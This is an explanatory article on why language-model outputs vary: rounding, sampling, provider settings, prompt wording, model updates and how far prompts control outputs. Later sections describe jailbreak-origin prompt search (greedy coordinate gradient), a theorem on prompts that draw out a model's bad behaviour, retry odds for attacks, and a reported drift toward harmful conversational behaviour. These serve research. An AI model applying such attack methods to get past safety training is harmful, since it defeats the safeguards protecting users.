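Repeatable arithmetic also matters in training. In reinforcement learning, a server runs the model to generate answers, and a training program then adjusts the weights using the probability of each token in those answers. If the training program rounds differently from the server, it uses slightly wrong probabilities. In a test by Xin and colleagues, a small model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 training steps with standard software. When the server and the training program used identical arithmetic, training remained stable and the reward reached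 0.843.

### Image generators

Whether a diffusion model needs any random numbers after the starting noise depends on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise. At each step, the model estimates which part of the current picture is noise. The sampler uses this to estimate the finished picture, then adds back a smaller amount of noise for the next step. A general form of the step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat{\varepsilon} + \sigma_t z$$

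Here x̂₀ is the current estimate of the finished picture, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise. The number α rises towards 1 as the picture becomes clearer, z is fresh random noise, and σ sets how much of it the sampler adds. Some samplers add fresh noise at almost every step. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) normally sets σ to zero, so the last term disappears and only the estimated noise goes back in. The starting noise, the prompt and the settings then determine the picture, apart from rounding errors.

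Samplers that add fresh noise can also repeat a picture if the seed stays the same, but DDIM has fewer random draws to track. With either kind of sampler, changing the picture's size changes the starting noise, and the same seed can give different noise on a GPU than on a CPU.

Rounding affects image generators too, but usually less visibly. In a diffusion model, a small numerical difference tends to shift the colours of some pixels slightly, because the model doesn't choose between tokens at each step. The difference can still grow over many steps. Some newer image generators produce pictures token by token, and these can diverge as text does.

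### What has to stay the same

Reproducing an output exactly requires keeping all of the following fixed. Users of a hosted model control only some of them, depending on the provider.

- The weights. It is safest to keep a copy, because retraining may not recreate them. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that even a full release of a model's code, data and other components does not ensure that somebody else can rebuild identical weights.
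- The software, including the serving program, the kernels, the compiler and the number format. For a system like Detent, this also includes the values that its operators tuned for the expected traffic.
- The hardware, meaning both the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share the model. Dividing a sum among four GPUs instead of two can change the order of addition.
- The settings, such as the temperature, any top-k or top-p limit, the seed and the maximum length. For an image, they also include the sampler, the number of steps and the picture size. On a shared server, a repeatable mode has to be on as well.
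- The full context, from the system prompt and earlier turns to any date or time that the software inserts.
- The responses of outside tools. Developers can record these and replay them in a test, but an agent in live use needs current ones.

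## What is lost without sampling, and do providers let users turn it off?

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, makes it easier to get the same text twice, but it can also produce repetitive text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues reported that the language models of the time often kept repeating a phrase when used this way. They introduced top-p sampling as a remedy and found that its output came closer to human writing in diversity and quality.

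The loops arise because the model's own output becomes part of its context. Models learn from their training text that repeated patterns tend to continue, so a sentence that has just occurred twice is likely to occur again. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to starting the sentence a third time. Greedy decoding starts it again, the third copy makes a fourth even more probable, and the loop may never end. Sampling would leave the loop at this point one time in five, but it can still get stuck if the probability of another copy rises quickly enough.

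Greedy decoding doesn't always cause this problem in newer models. In the test by Xin and colleagues described above, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved about 94% of school-level mathematics problems using greedy decoding. But the risk remains, especially in long answers, where a loop has more chances to begin. Alibaba advises against greedy decoding when its Qwen3 models reason before answering, because it can lead to endless repetition.

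### Why training and creative work need different attempts

One common method of reinforcement learning has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and n is the number of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. (Many versions also divide A by the spread of the rewards.) If one of four attempts is correct and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. The correct attempt then has an A of 0.75, and the others have an A of −0.25 each.

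With greedy decoding, all four attempts would be the same. They would earn the same reward, every A would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Training also couldn't find a better solution to which the model assigns a slightly lower probability. Training needs both different attempts and repeatable arithmetic, and the two are compatible.

Creative uses also need variation. With greedy decoding, a "regenerate" button would return the same text each time, and everyone who asked for a bakery name in the same words would get the same suggestion. Users can still get variety without sampling by asking for ten names at once, or by asking for another name in the same chat, where the model's input includes its earlier suggestion.

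Sampling also shows how the model divides its probability between answers. If it gives one verdict on 60% of draws and the opposite verdict on 40%, greedy decoding returns only one of them, whereas repeated sampling would show the user that the model is unsure. Agreement between samples is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, since a model can repeat the same error every time, as ChatGPT did with some of the marketing hypotheses.

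### The argument in *Stochastic CHAOS*

Thinking Machines treated varying output at temperature zero as a bug to fix. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) objects to making exact repetition the default. It argues that a language model represents a distribution over possible answers, so a single answer per prompt hides both what the model can do and how it can fail.

Their first experiment used four tasks from GLUE, a well-known set of language-understanding tests. Seventeen models, including versions of Llama, Claude and GPT-4o, answered the original questions and three sets of reworded ones with the same correct answers. The researchers compared a single greedy answer with the most common of ten sampled answers. For each method, they divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals. A ratio of 1 means rewording did not lower average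 accuracy. Claude's ratios were between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with the most common sampled answer. Most of the other models also had higher ratios with sampling.

In the second experiment, models had to classify online reviews and Reddit comments by sentiment and detect sarcasm. The prompts contained four or eight worked examples. Joshi and colleagues chose a dataset released in late 2024 to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training. For most models, accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points higher with a vote over 16 samples than with one greedy answer.

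A vote over several samples can beat the model's top choice when a label can be worded in more than one way. If each label were a single token, a vote over many samples would usually settle on the most probable label, which greedy decoding would choose anyway. But suppose the first word of the answer is "sarcastic" with probability 0.40, "not" with 0.35 and "sincere" with 0.25. Greedy decoding chooses "sarcastic", although 60% of sampled answers would say that the comment isn't. Joshi and colleagues calculate that if 60% of samples are correct, a vote over nine gives the correct label about 73% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when most samples are wrong. If only 40% are correct, the vote is correct about 27% of the time.

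These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. They compare one greedy answer with 10 or 16 sampled answers, so the gains combine the effects of sampling and voting, and generating the extra answers takes far more computing. A comparison with one sampled answer would separate the two effects. More importantly, a vote over samples can itself be repeatable if the seeds and the arithmetic are fixed. The experiments therefore show what is lost by relying on one greedy answer, but not what is lost by making inference repeatable.

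The evidence also has gaps. Many of the models are several generations old, and the caption of the graph of accuracy against number of samples still contains the word "Placeholder".

Joshi and colleagues also argue that greedy tests underestimate danger because rare harmful answers appear only when researchers sample repeatedly. This is a serious problem if the product samples. A model that gives a dangerous answer to some prompt on 2% of draws would probably pass a greedy test of that prompt, then give the dangerous answer to about one in fifty users who sent it. If the product also used greedy decoding, the test would match what users get from that prompt.

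They add that repeatable inference helps attackers, because an attack that works once will keep working. That is true, but sampling offers little protection against an attacker who can retry. An attack that succeeds on 2% of draws has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

### Recorded seeds give variety and exact repetition

Joshi and colleagues accept that some work needs exact repetition, including debugging and regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file once in 200 runs, its developers need to recreate that run to find the cause. If outputs change after an engineer updates the serving software, exact repetition rules out chance as the explanation.

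Auditors also need to control the random draws. A stored transcript shows what a model produced, but not what it would have produced if one fact had been different. An auditor who suspects that a lending system treats applicants unfairly might change only the postcode and run the request again. Without that control, a different answer could be due to the postcode or to chance.

Scientific replication doesn't always require identical text. Joshi and colleagues propose a weaker standard, distributional reproducibility, under which individual answers may differ but their frequencies stay the same. This is enough for another laboratory to check a claim that a model solves 70% of a set of problems, but checking a claim about one particular answer requires the same text.

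Sampling with recorded seeds can serve both purposes on a system that keeps its arithmetic and each request's random numbers fixed, as some of the serving programs in the previous section do. A tester could run a prompt with seeds 1 to 100 and save each answer with its seed. The answers would show how behaviour varies, and if seeds 12, 37 and 80 produced failures, the tester could recreate those three runs exactly.

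Recorded seeds are less useful for judging whether a fix has worked. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities, so the same random numbers can select different tokens. Suppose a prompt fails on 3% of runs, and an edit randomly changes which seeds fail without changing that rate. If three recorded seeds failed before the edit, there is about a 91% chance that all three will pass after it. To find out whether the failure rate has fallen, the developer has to run many seeds, including new ones.

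### What Anthropic's customers can still set

Developers reach a hosted model through an API, which lets their programs send requests to it. They used to be able to choose the temperature for most models, but Anthropic has been removing this option. It had already narrowed the option in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both.

Claude Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April 2026, and its successor Opus 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic applies the same rule to Sonnet 5. In its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to remove all three settings. The same settings can cause errors on Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026. Users of these models therefore can't request greedy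 decoding by setting the temperature to zero.

In its guides to Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic doesn't explain the removal or promise that the same request will give the same output. It recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. A prompt can make one answer much more probable, but it doesn't turn off sampling.

Developers can still choose an effort level. Sonnet 5.5 has five, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes effort as the control for how deeply the model thinks, how long it takes and how much it costs. Effort doesn't replace temperature, because a model's output can vary from run to run at any effort level.

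Some older models still accept the sampling settings. Haiku 4.5, for example, accepts either temperature or top-p, according to Anthropic. But fewer models will accept these settings as older ones are retired, and Anthropic plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November 2026.

Software between the developer and the model can hide the change. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, silently ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7, according to its documentation. A developer who sets the temperature to zero there still gets an answer and may wrongly believe that sampling is off. An error at least reveals the problem, as in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, where the makers of the code editor Cursor traced a failure to their program, which was still sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through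 Amazon's cloud service.

### A draw that only the provider can check

Anthropic now uses the random draw to mark text as the work of its models. The watermark influences which words the model picks, so that a long enough text contains a statistical pattern, and it adds no hidden characters. Raschka explains that the program derives a pseudo-random seed from a secret key and the preceding tokens, uses the seed to score the candidate tokens, and favours those with high scores. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether a text's tokens tend to score high.

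The watermark depends on random sampling. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* describes the random draw as its entire raw material. Greedy decoding has no random draw for the watermark to influence, and Anthropic warns that on six older models the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the sampling settings. Anthropic might have removed the settings to protect the watermark, but its guides to Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 don't give a reason.

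The watermark uses a seed, but it doesn't give users repeatable answers. They don't have the key, and in a statement quoted by 404 Media, Anthropic says the choice of words is still random. Anthropic also claims that the watermark has no practical effect on the output's quality or content.

### Other providers and open-weight models

OpenAI has taken a different approach to repeatability. As of 2024, according to Joshi and colleagues, its API accepted a seed and returned a "system fingerprint", a label that helped developers notice when the company had changed the system behind the model. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output, even with the same seed and settings. Google's models have also offered sampling settings. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide for programmers, includes sample code that sends a temperature and a top-p value to a preview version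 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A provider may not accept the same settings for its next model, so developers need to check each model they use.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the people who run it decide how to turn its probabilities into text, without depending on a provider's choices. They can use greedy decoding for a regression test, sample with recorded seeds for a safety test, and sample freely for a writing assistant. Programs such as Ollama make this possible on a personal computer, though large models need much more expensive hardware.

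People who use an open-weight model through another company's server give up part of this control, because the host decides which settings to offer and can change the software or the model.

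## Is a repeatable model a predictable one?

A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still surprise people, because they keep sending it inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a hypothetical model A might fail at random on 1% of runs, whatever the input, while model B always fails on the same ten of 1,000 inputs and never on the other 990. If users send each of the 1,000 inputs once, model B fails ten times and model A about ten times, so both have a failure rate of 1% per use.

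Suppose software checks each result, for example by running the generated code, and retries the request once after a failure. Model A's retry also fails 1% of the time, so its overall failure rate falls to 0.01%. Model B repeats the same failure, so its rate stays at 1%.

Trying each input once is enough to list all of model B's failures. No such list exists for model A, which can fail on any input. But model B, the repeatable one, is less predictable when a user sends a new input, because nobody knows whether it will handle that input, while model A still has a 1% chance of failing.

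Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, with some inputs that rarely fail and some that nearly always do. If p is the share of runs on which a given input fails, the failure rate after one retry is the average of p² over all inputs:

$$\overline{p^2} = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here p̄ is the average failure rate, and Var(p) measures how much the rate differs between inputs. Model A's rate is the same for every input, so the total is 0.01², or 0.01%. Model B's variance is 0.0099, so its total is 1%. A developer who knows only the average failure rate can't tell how much retrying will help.

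### How a seed or greedy decoding changes the failures

With a fixed seed, a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, whether that answer is good or bad. If the operator of model A fixed the seed, about ten of the 1,000 inputs would probably fail, and those inputs would fail every time. The average failure rate would still be about 1%, but a retry would help only with a new seed. Model A would then behave much like model B.

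Greedy decoding can have a lower or higher average failure rate than sampling. Suppose each answer is a single token, either right or wrong. On 80 of 100 inputs, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 10%, so greedy decoding is always right. On the other 20, the wrong answer has a probability of 70%, so greedy decoding is always wrong. Sampling would fail on 22% of uses and greedy decoding on 20%. If the wrong answer had a probability of 55% on those 20 inputs instead, sampling would fail on 19% of uses and greedy decoding still on 20%.

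Greedy decoding also makes retries useless on those 20 inputs, where sampling would sometimes have produced the right answer. Longer answers are harder to analyse, because a series of likely tokens can lead to an unlikely conclusion.

### Small changes of wording

People can often predict how a colleague will respond to a reworded request, because the wording makes little difference if the meaning is the same. For a language model, a reworded request is a new input, and the model may answer it differently even if it always gives the same answer to the original. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats consistency over repeated runs and robustness to paraphrases or formatting changes as separate things to measure.

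Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for tasks in which a model sorts texts into classes. They had a model reword the instructions and then ran each text under 30 wordings, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, so that nearly all the variation came from the wording. The sensitivity of the model on a text x is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c)\ln p(c)$$

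where C is the number of classes and p(c) is the share of wordings under which the model chooses class c. (Strictly, p(c) averages the model's probabilities over the wordings, which comes to almost the same thing without sampling.) Sensitivity is 0 if every wording leads to the same class and 1 if the choices spread evenly over all the classes. The other measure, consistency, compares two texts that belong in the same class. It is 1 if the model distributes its choices in the same way for both, and 0 if the choices don't overlap at all.

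Both measures can help find where the instructions are unclear, and sensitivity can do this before anyone has labelled the correct answers. Neither shows whether the answers are right, since a model that put every text in the same wrong class would score perfectly on both.

In one of their tests, Llama 3 classified questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a location or a number. It correctly classified "When did the Hindenburg crash?" as a number question under 17 of the 30 wordings. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, so the researchers added a sentence explaining that dates count as numbers. The model then classified the Hindenburg question correctly under 29 wordings, and the share of correct classifications across all ten questions rose from 51% to 86%.

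Another question shows why low sensitivity isn't enough. Llama 3 misclassified "What color is indigo?" under all 30 wordings; the intended class was entity. After the researchers added to the instructions that colours count as entities, it classified the question correctly under all 30. It had failed consistently because the instructions left out a convention it couldn't have guessed. These are hand-picked examples from a 2024 model, so they don't show how common the problem is today.

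### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have overestimated the effect of wording because they scored the answers too rigidly. A common way to score multiple-choice tests is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, rather than check the answer it would write. Relabeling the options from letters to numbers can change the result of this comparison even if the model would have written the right answer in both cases.

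The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, using greedy decoding throughout. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model instead judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

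*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a language model's judgments agree poorly with one another when researchers reword its judging instructions. But Hua and colleagues got similar results with a different judge, and people who marked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge. Scores on mathematics problems also varied little when a program that recognised equivalent expressions marked the answers. Rigid scoring therefore seems to explain much of the sensitivity in earlier tests.

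It doesn't explain all of it. Human markers found that only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all twelve templates or wrongly under all twelve. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. This standard is demanding, since a question fails if even one template gives a different result. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of doing so, 27% of questions would fail. Still, a developer who tested one of these templates once could not assume that an individual question would come out the same way under another, even with a stable average and no sampling.

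### Results from 2026

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on benchmark questions changed in ways that should not affect the correct answer. The changes were typos and spacing errors, padding with extra characters, added context such as a persona, and paraphrasing. For each kind of change, the table shows the drop in accuracy under the worst variant, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

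| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | 6.5% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Padding | 1.9% | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Added context | 1.6% | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| Paraphrase | 0.4% | 5.7% | 0.0% |

Paraphrasing barely affected Claude, but typos were a problem for all three models. Padding affected the small Llama model much more than the larger models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. The figures also reflect the worst of several variants, so the drops are larger than a typical user would see.

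Romanou and colleagues estimate that these changes in wording account for up to half of a model's variation between right and wrong answers. The rest comes from some questions being consistently harder than others. They ran each prompt only once, so that estimate also includes any random variation between runs. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have successors.

Other tests in 2026 gave mixed results on whether rewording a prompt changes a model's output. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 prompts, carefully checked paraphrases caused no statistically reliable shift in the models' overall choices. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of what models write, Mistral Large 4 was the most affected model, with a mean score of 5.16 for the original prompt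 and between 5.27 and 7.97 for five rewordings. Wording can have a larger effect when a prompt is open-ended and creative. The researchers also used only ten answers per rewording, so chance may explain part of the spread.

### Do harder tasks lead to more random failures?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the balance between random and systematic failure changes with the task and the model. They divided a model's error into two parts:

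$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of individual results around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error, summed over all questions, that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and approaches 1 if the errors are almost entirely inconsistent.

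If a test scores each success as 1 and each failure as 0, an input that fails on a share p of runs has an error of p, a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). Model A therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, and model B has an error-incoherence of 0. With this scoring, error-incoherence equals the share of failures that a single retry would remove, if software can detect the failures and only the random draw changes between runs.

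Hägele and colleagues used this kind of scoring for the unit tests in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related measure based on the probabilities of the options. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Besides programming, the tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question.

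Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in the programming tasks. This could be because difficult questions produce both long reasoning and inconsistent errors, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two groups. Accuracy was similar, but errors were less consistent in the longer answers. In contrast, asking for more reasoning through the models' settings improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

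The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, the share of errors that came from variance fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors became more random.

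Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. This is equivalent to retrying model A and model B. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, because their actions can be impossible to undo.

On GPQA and MMLU, both the seed and the worked examples in the prompt changed from sample to sample. Some of the measured variance on those tests therefore comes from sensitivity to the prompt, which retrying an identical prompt would not remove.

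### Objections to the Hot Mess paper

Hägele and colleagues concluded more broadly that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that their measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, while a broken program that always returned the same answer would count as coherent. He also argues that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments, and that none of them supports conclusions about superintelligent systems.

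Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that parts of the accompanying blog post had been sloppy, and the team revised it. He defended the paper, writing that its measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, which is separate from its total error. He called the measure's relationship with model size complex but its relationship with task length "extremely robust". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the ICLR conference abstract uses "incoherence".

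*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer answers vary more but questions why. For many questions, short reasoning can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while longer reasoning can support more. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. Comparing answers to the same question can't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

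A higher failure rate doesn't necessarily raise error-incoherence, at least with pass/fail scoring. If the failure rate on every input rose from 10% to 50%, error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The link between difficulty and error-incoherence therefore doesn't follow trivially from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, contrary to a comment on RobertM's post.

The correlation between length and inconsistent errors is useful to developers whatever its cause, because it suggests that retrying might fix a larger share of failures on long tasks than on short ones. The forecast about future AI is much less certain because it extrapolates from 2025 models and from tasks with a known correct answer, which a hidden goal doesn't have.

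### When the provider changes the model

An update replaces some or all of the model's weights, so the same prompt, seed and settings can produce a different text. A language model uses largely the same weights for poetry, arithmetic and refund requests, so training that improves one task can alter the probabilities in all the others. In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct one function without changing the rest. A list of known failures, like the ten inputs of model B, is therefore valid only for the version tested.

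Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, used greedy decoding to compare old and new versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They counted negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one did not. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered "blue whale", which the benchmark counts as correct, and its successor Qwen3 answered "howler monkey".

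On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems that the researchers compared. Each of the five updates broke 10 to 17 of those solutions, or at least 8%. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 121 to 296, and the updates broke 17 to 40 of those solutions. A new version can break old solutions and still have a higher average score, because it also solves problems that the old one got wrong.

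Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that could predict the flips, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large shift in probabilities between the versions. Several helped, but none worked best for every task and update. Flips also occurred outside the questions where the old model had low confidence, so a developer can't find them all by rechecking only those answers.

Updates to hosted models can be harder to notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An unannounced update is a likely explanation, though outsiders can't confirm it.

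Announced changes can also break software that depends on the format of an answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of several Claude models on the same programming prompts. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one check the next. The researchers took this as a sign of unannounced changes to the provider's systems, though sampling could also explain it.

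## How far can instructions determine what a model does?

A developer who can't set a model's temperature or stop the provider from updating the model can still change the prompt. A single sentence can make a chatbot answer in French, and long system prompts shape the behaviour of many commercial products. But a model doesn't follow instructions in a prompt as reliably as a computer executes code.

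Suppose a shop wants a manager to approve every refund above $100. In ordinary software, a programmer would write a check on the amount, and the program could not skip it. In a system prompt, the rule is only more input text, which changes how likely each next token is. If the rule cuts the chance of an unapproved refund from 30% to 0.1%, it works very well, but about one in a thousand of these refunds is still paid without approval.

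How much an instruction shifts a model's output depends on the model, the instruction and the rest of the text. Researchers who asked what prompts could achieve in principle reached quite different answers from those who measured what ordinary requests achieve in practice.

### Reaching an output and getting it by asking

The reachable set contains every output that some permitted prompt can produce from a given starting point. An output in this set can still be hard to get, because the prompt that produces it may be a string of unrelated words that nobody would think of typing, while a plain request for it fails.

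In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to map the reachable set. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and chose a target token for each. Then they searched for a short prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most probable next token. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they used an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient. It uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which token swaps in the prompt would help most, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. Other researchers had invented it to bypass chatbots' safety training.

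Prompts of up to ten tokens could reach the token that actually came next in the article more than 97% of the time, and the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, they reached 46% of them with the model Falcon-7b. A few of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets they reached, unlikely tokens didn't need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones.

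The 46% is a minimum, because a failed search doesn't prove that no working prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that for a single attention layer, which is one component of a language model, no prompt of a given length can produce certain outputs. This limit loosens in proportion to the prompt's length. They did not extend the proof to a whole model. The three models they tested were modest even in 2023, and steering one token is much easier than steering a paragraph. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that an output is safely out of reach just because the model hardly ever produces it under normal prompts.

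### How a prompt can make a rare behaviour common

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this worry into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of two parts:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here P is the model's output distribution before any prompt. P₋ is the part of P containing outputs that are bad in some respect, such as insulting remarks, and P₊ is the part containing good outputs. The weight α is P₋'s share of P, which safety training may have made very small.

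Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of a good part and a bad part, and a prompt changes how much weight each part has. If the text so far looks like something the bad part would write, the model's next sentence is more likely to come from that part. The number β describes how different the two parts are. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β on average. If β is 5, this factor is about 148, so three such sentences would raise the bad part's odds from one to a million to about three to one.

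The theorem states that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough to make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

"Almost" here means within ε, on a scale that scores behaviour from −1 to +1. With β at 5, ε at 0.05 and α at one in a million, the formula gives 3.6, so four sentences are enough. If better training makes the bad part another million times rarer, the formula gives 6.4, or seven sentences. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so a large improvement in training adds only a little protection. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one helps even less, since choosing among 100 answers adds only about one sentence to the required length.

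The result depends on three assumptions. The weight of the bad part must be above zero. The two parts must keep differing by at least β per sentence, on average, as the text grows. The bad part must also keep behaving badly whatever the prompt contains, which is the strongest assumption of the three. A language model doesn't necessarily contain such a persistent bad part just because it gives every possible text some tiny probability.

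Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in. They trained a copy of Meta's chat model Llama 2 13B to express disagreeable attitudes, then prompted the original model with text the copy had generated. The original began to express the same attitudes after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. From some evidence in their results, they also conjecture that safety training makes the bad part rarer but easier to distinguish from the rest, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it out.

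The theorem shows that a harmful prompt exists, but not that a user can get it past a real service. A provider can limit the length of prompts or block suspicious ones before they reach the model. The prompt in the proof is a sample of the unwanted behaviour, which the model then continues, rather than a request for it. Much the same arithmetic should apply to behaviour that a user wants, which may help to explain why showing a model a few examples often works better than describing the result.

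### Apple's test of controllability

GenCtrl, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Apple and two universities, examines what a set of ordinary requests can make a model produce. Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation as a control process. The state is the text or picture so far, the control input is the user's next message, and the model turns both into a new state. A separate program then measures the property of interest, such as the length of a sentence or the number of cars in a picture.

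To estimate the reachable set from one opening, they run many conversations with randomly chosen requests and record which values appear. They divide the range of possible values into N bins and count a bin as reachable if the requests land in it with a probability of at least p. The chance that m conversations all miss such a bin is at most (1 − p)^m, and the chance that they miss at least one of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below a chosen risk δ requires

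$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten bins and both p and δ at 5%, the formula gives 104 conversations. It applies to any generator because it uses no information about the model's internals. It is also conservative, since about 40 conversations were enough when the researchers repeated one estimate 200 times to check it.

Cheng and colleagues' strict definition of controllable covers every opening, so they repeat the procedure for a sample of openings and keep only the bins that appear for every opening sampled. They accept a result that holds for 90% of possible openings, which requires sampling at least 57 openings at their settings.

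In the main experiment, three small open-weight models were asked for a story with a given level of formality, for example 25.65%. A neural network scored the story's formality. If the score was too far off, the next message told the model whether the text was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured levels. The conversations opened with unrelated remarks written by another model and lasted up to five turns.

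Without examples, none of the three models (Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and SmolLM3-3B) was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them tended to write too formally. With five example sentences in the first request, Qwen and Gemma became fully controllable by the fifth turn, with 95% confidence, but SmolLM3 did not. Five examples in a single turn helped Qwen and Gemma more than five turns of feedback did, while SmolLM3 benefited more from the feedback.

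Feedback often failed to bring the models closer to the target. Qwen, the most accurate of the three, needed only one correction when the target was 25.65%. Its first sentence, about being tired of the weather, scored 12.27%, and its second scored 25.24%. But when the target was 96.31%, its first four attempts scored between 99.6% and 99.8%. It kept changing the last words of a sentence that began "Kindly proceed to the designated location", and its fifth attempt was the same as its second. In other conversations, Qwen and Gemma overshot the target after a correction.

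Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones could produce a wider range of formality. But without examples, the 14-billion-weight model still missed the requested level by an average of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for picking a level at random.

Part of this error probably comes from the task. People would disagree about what 25.65% formality means, and the models could not see how the scoring program worked. The researchers checked that texts with extreme scores exist, but a careful human writer might also miss such a target several times.

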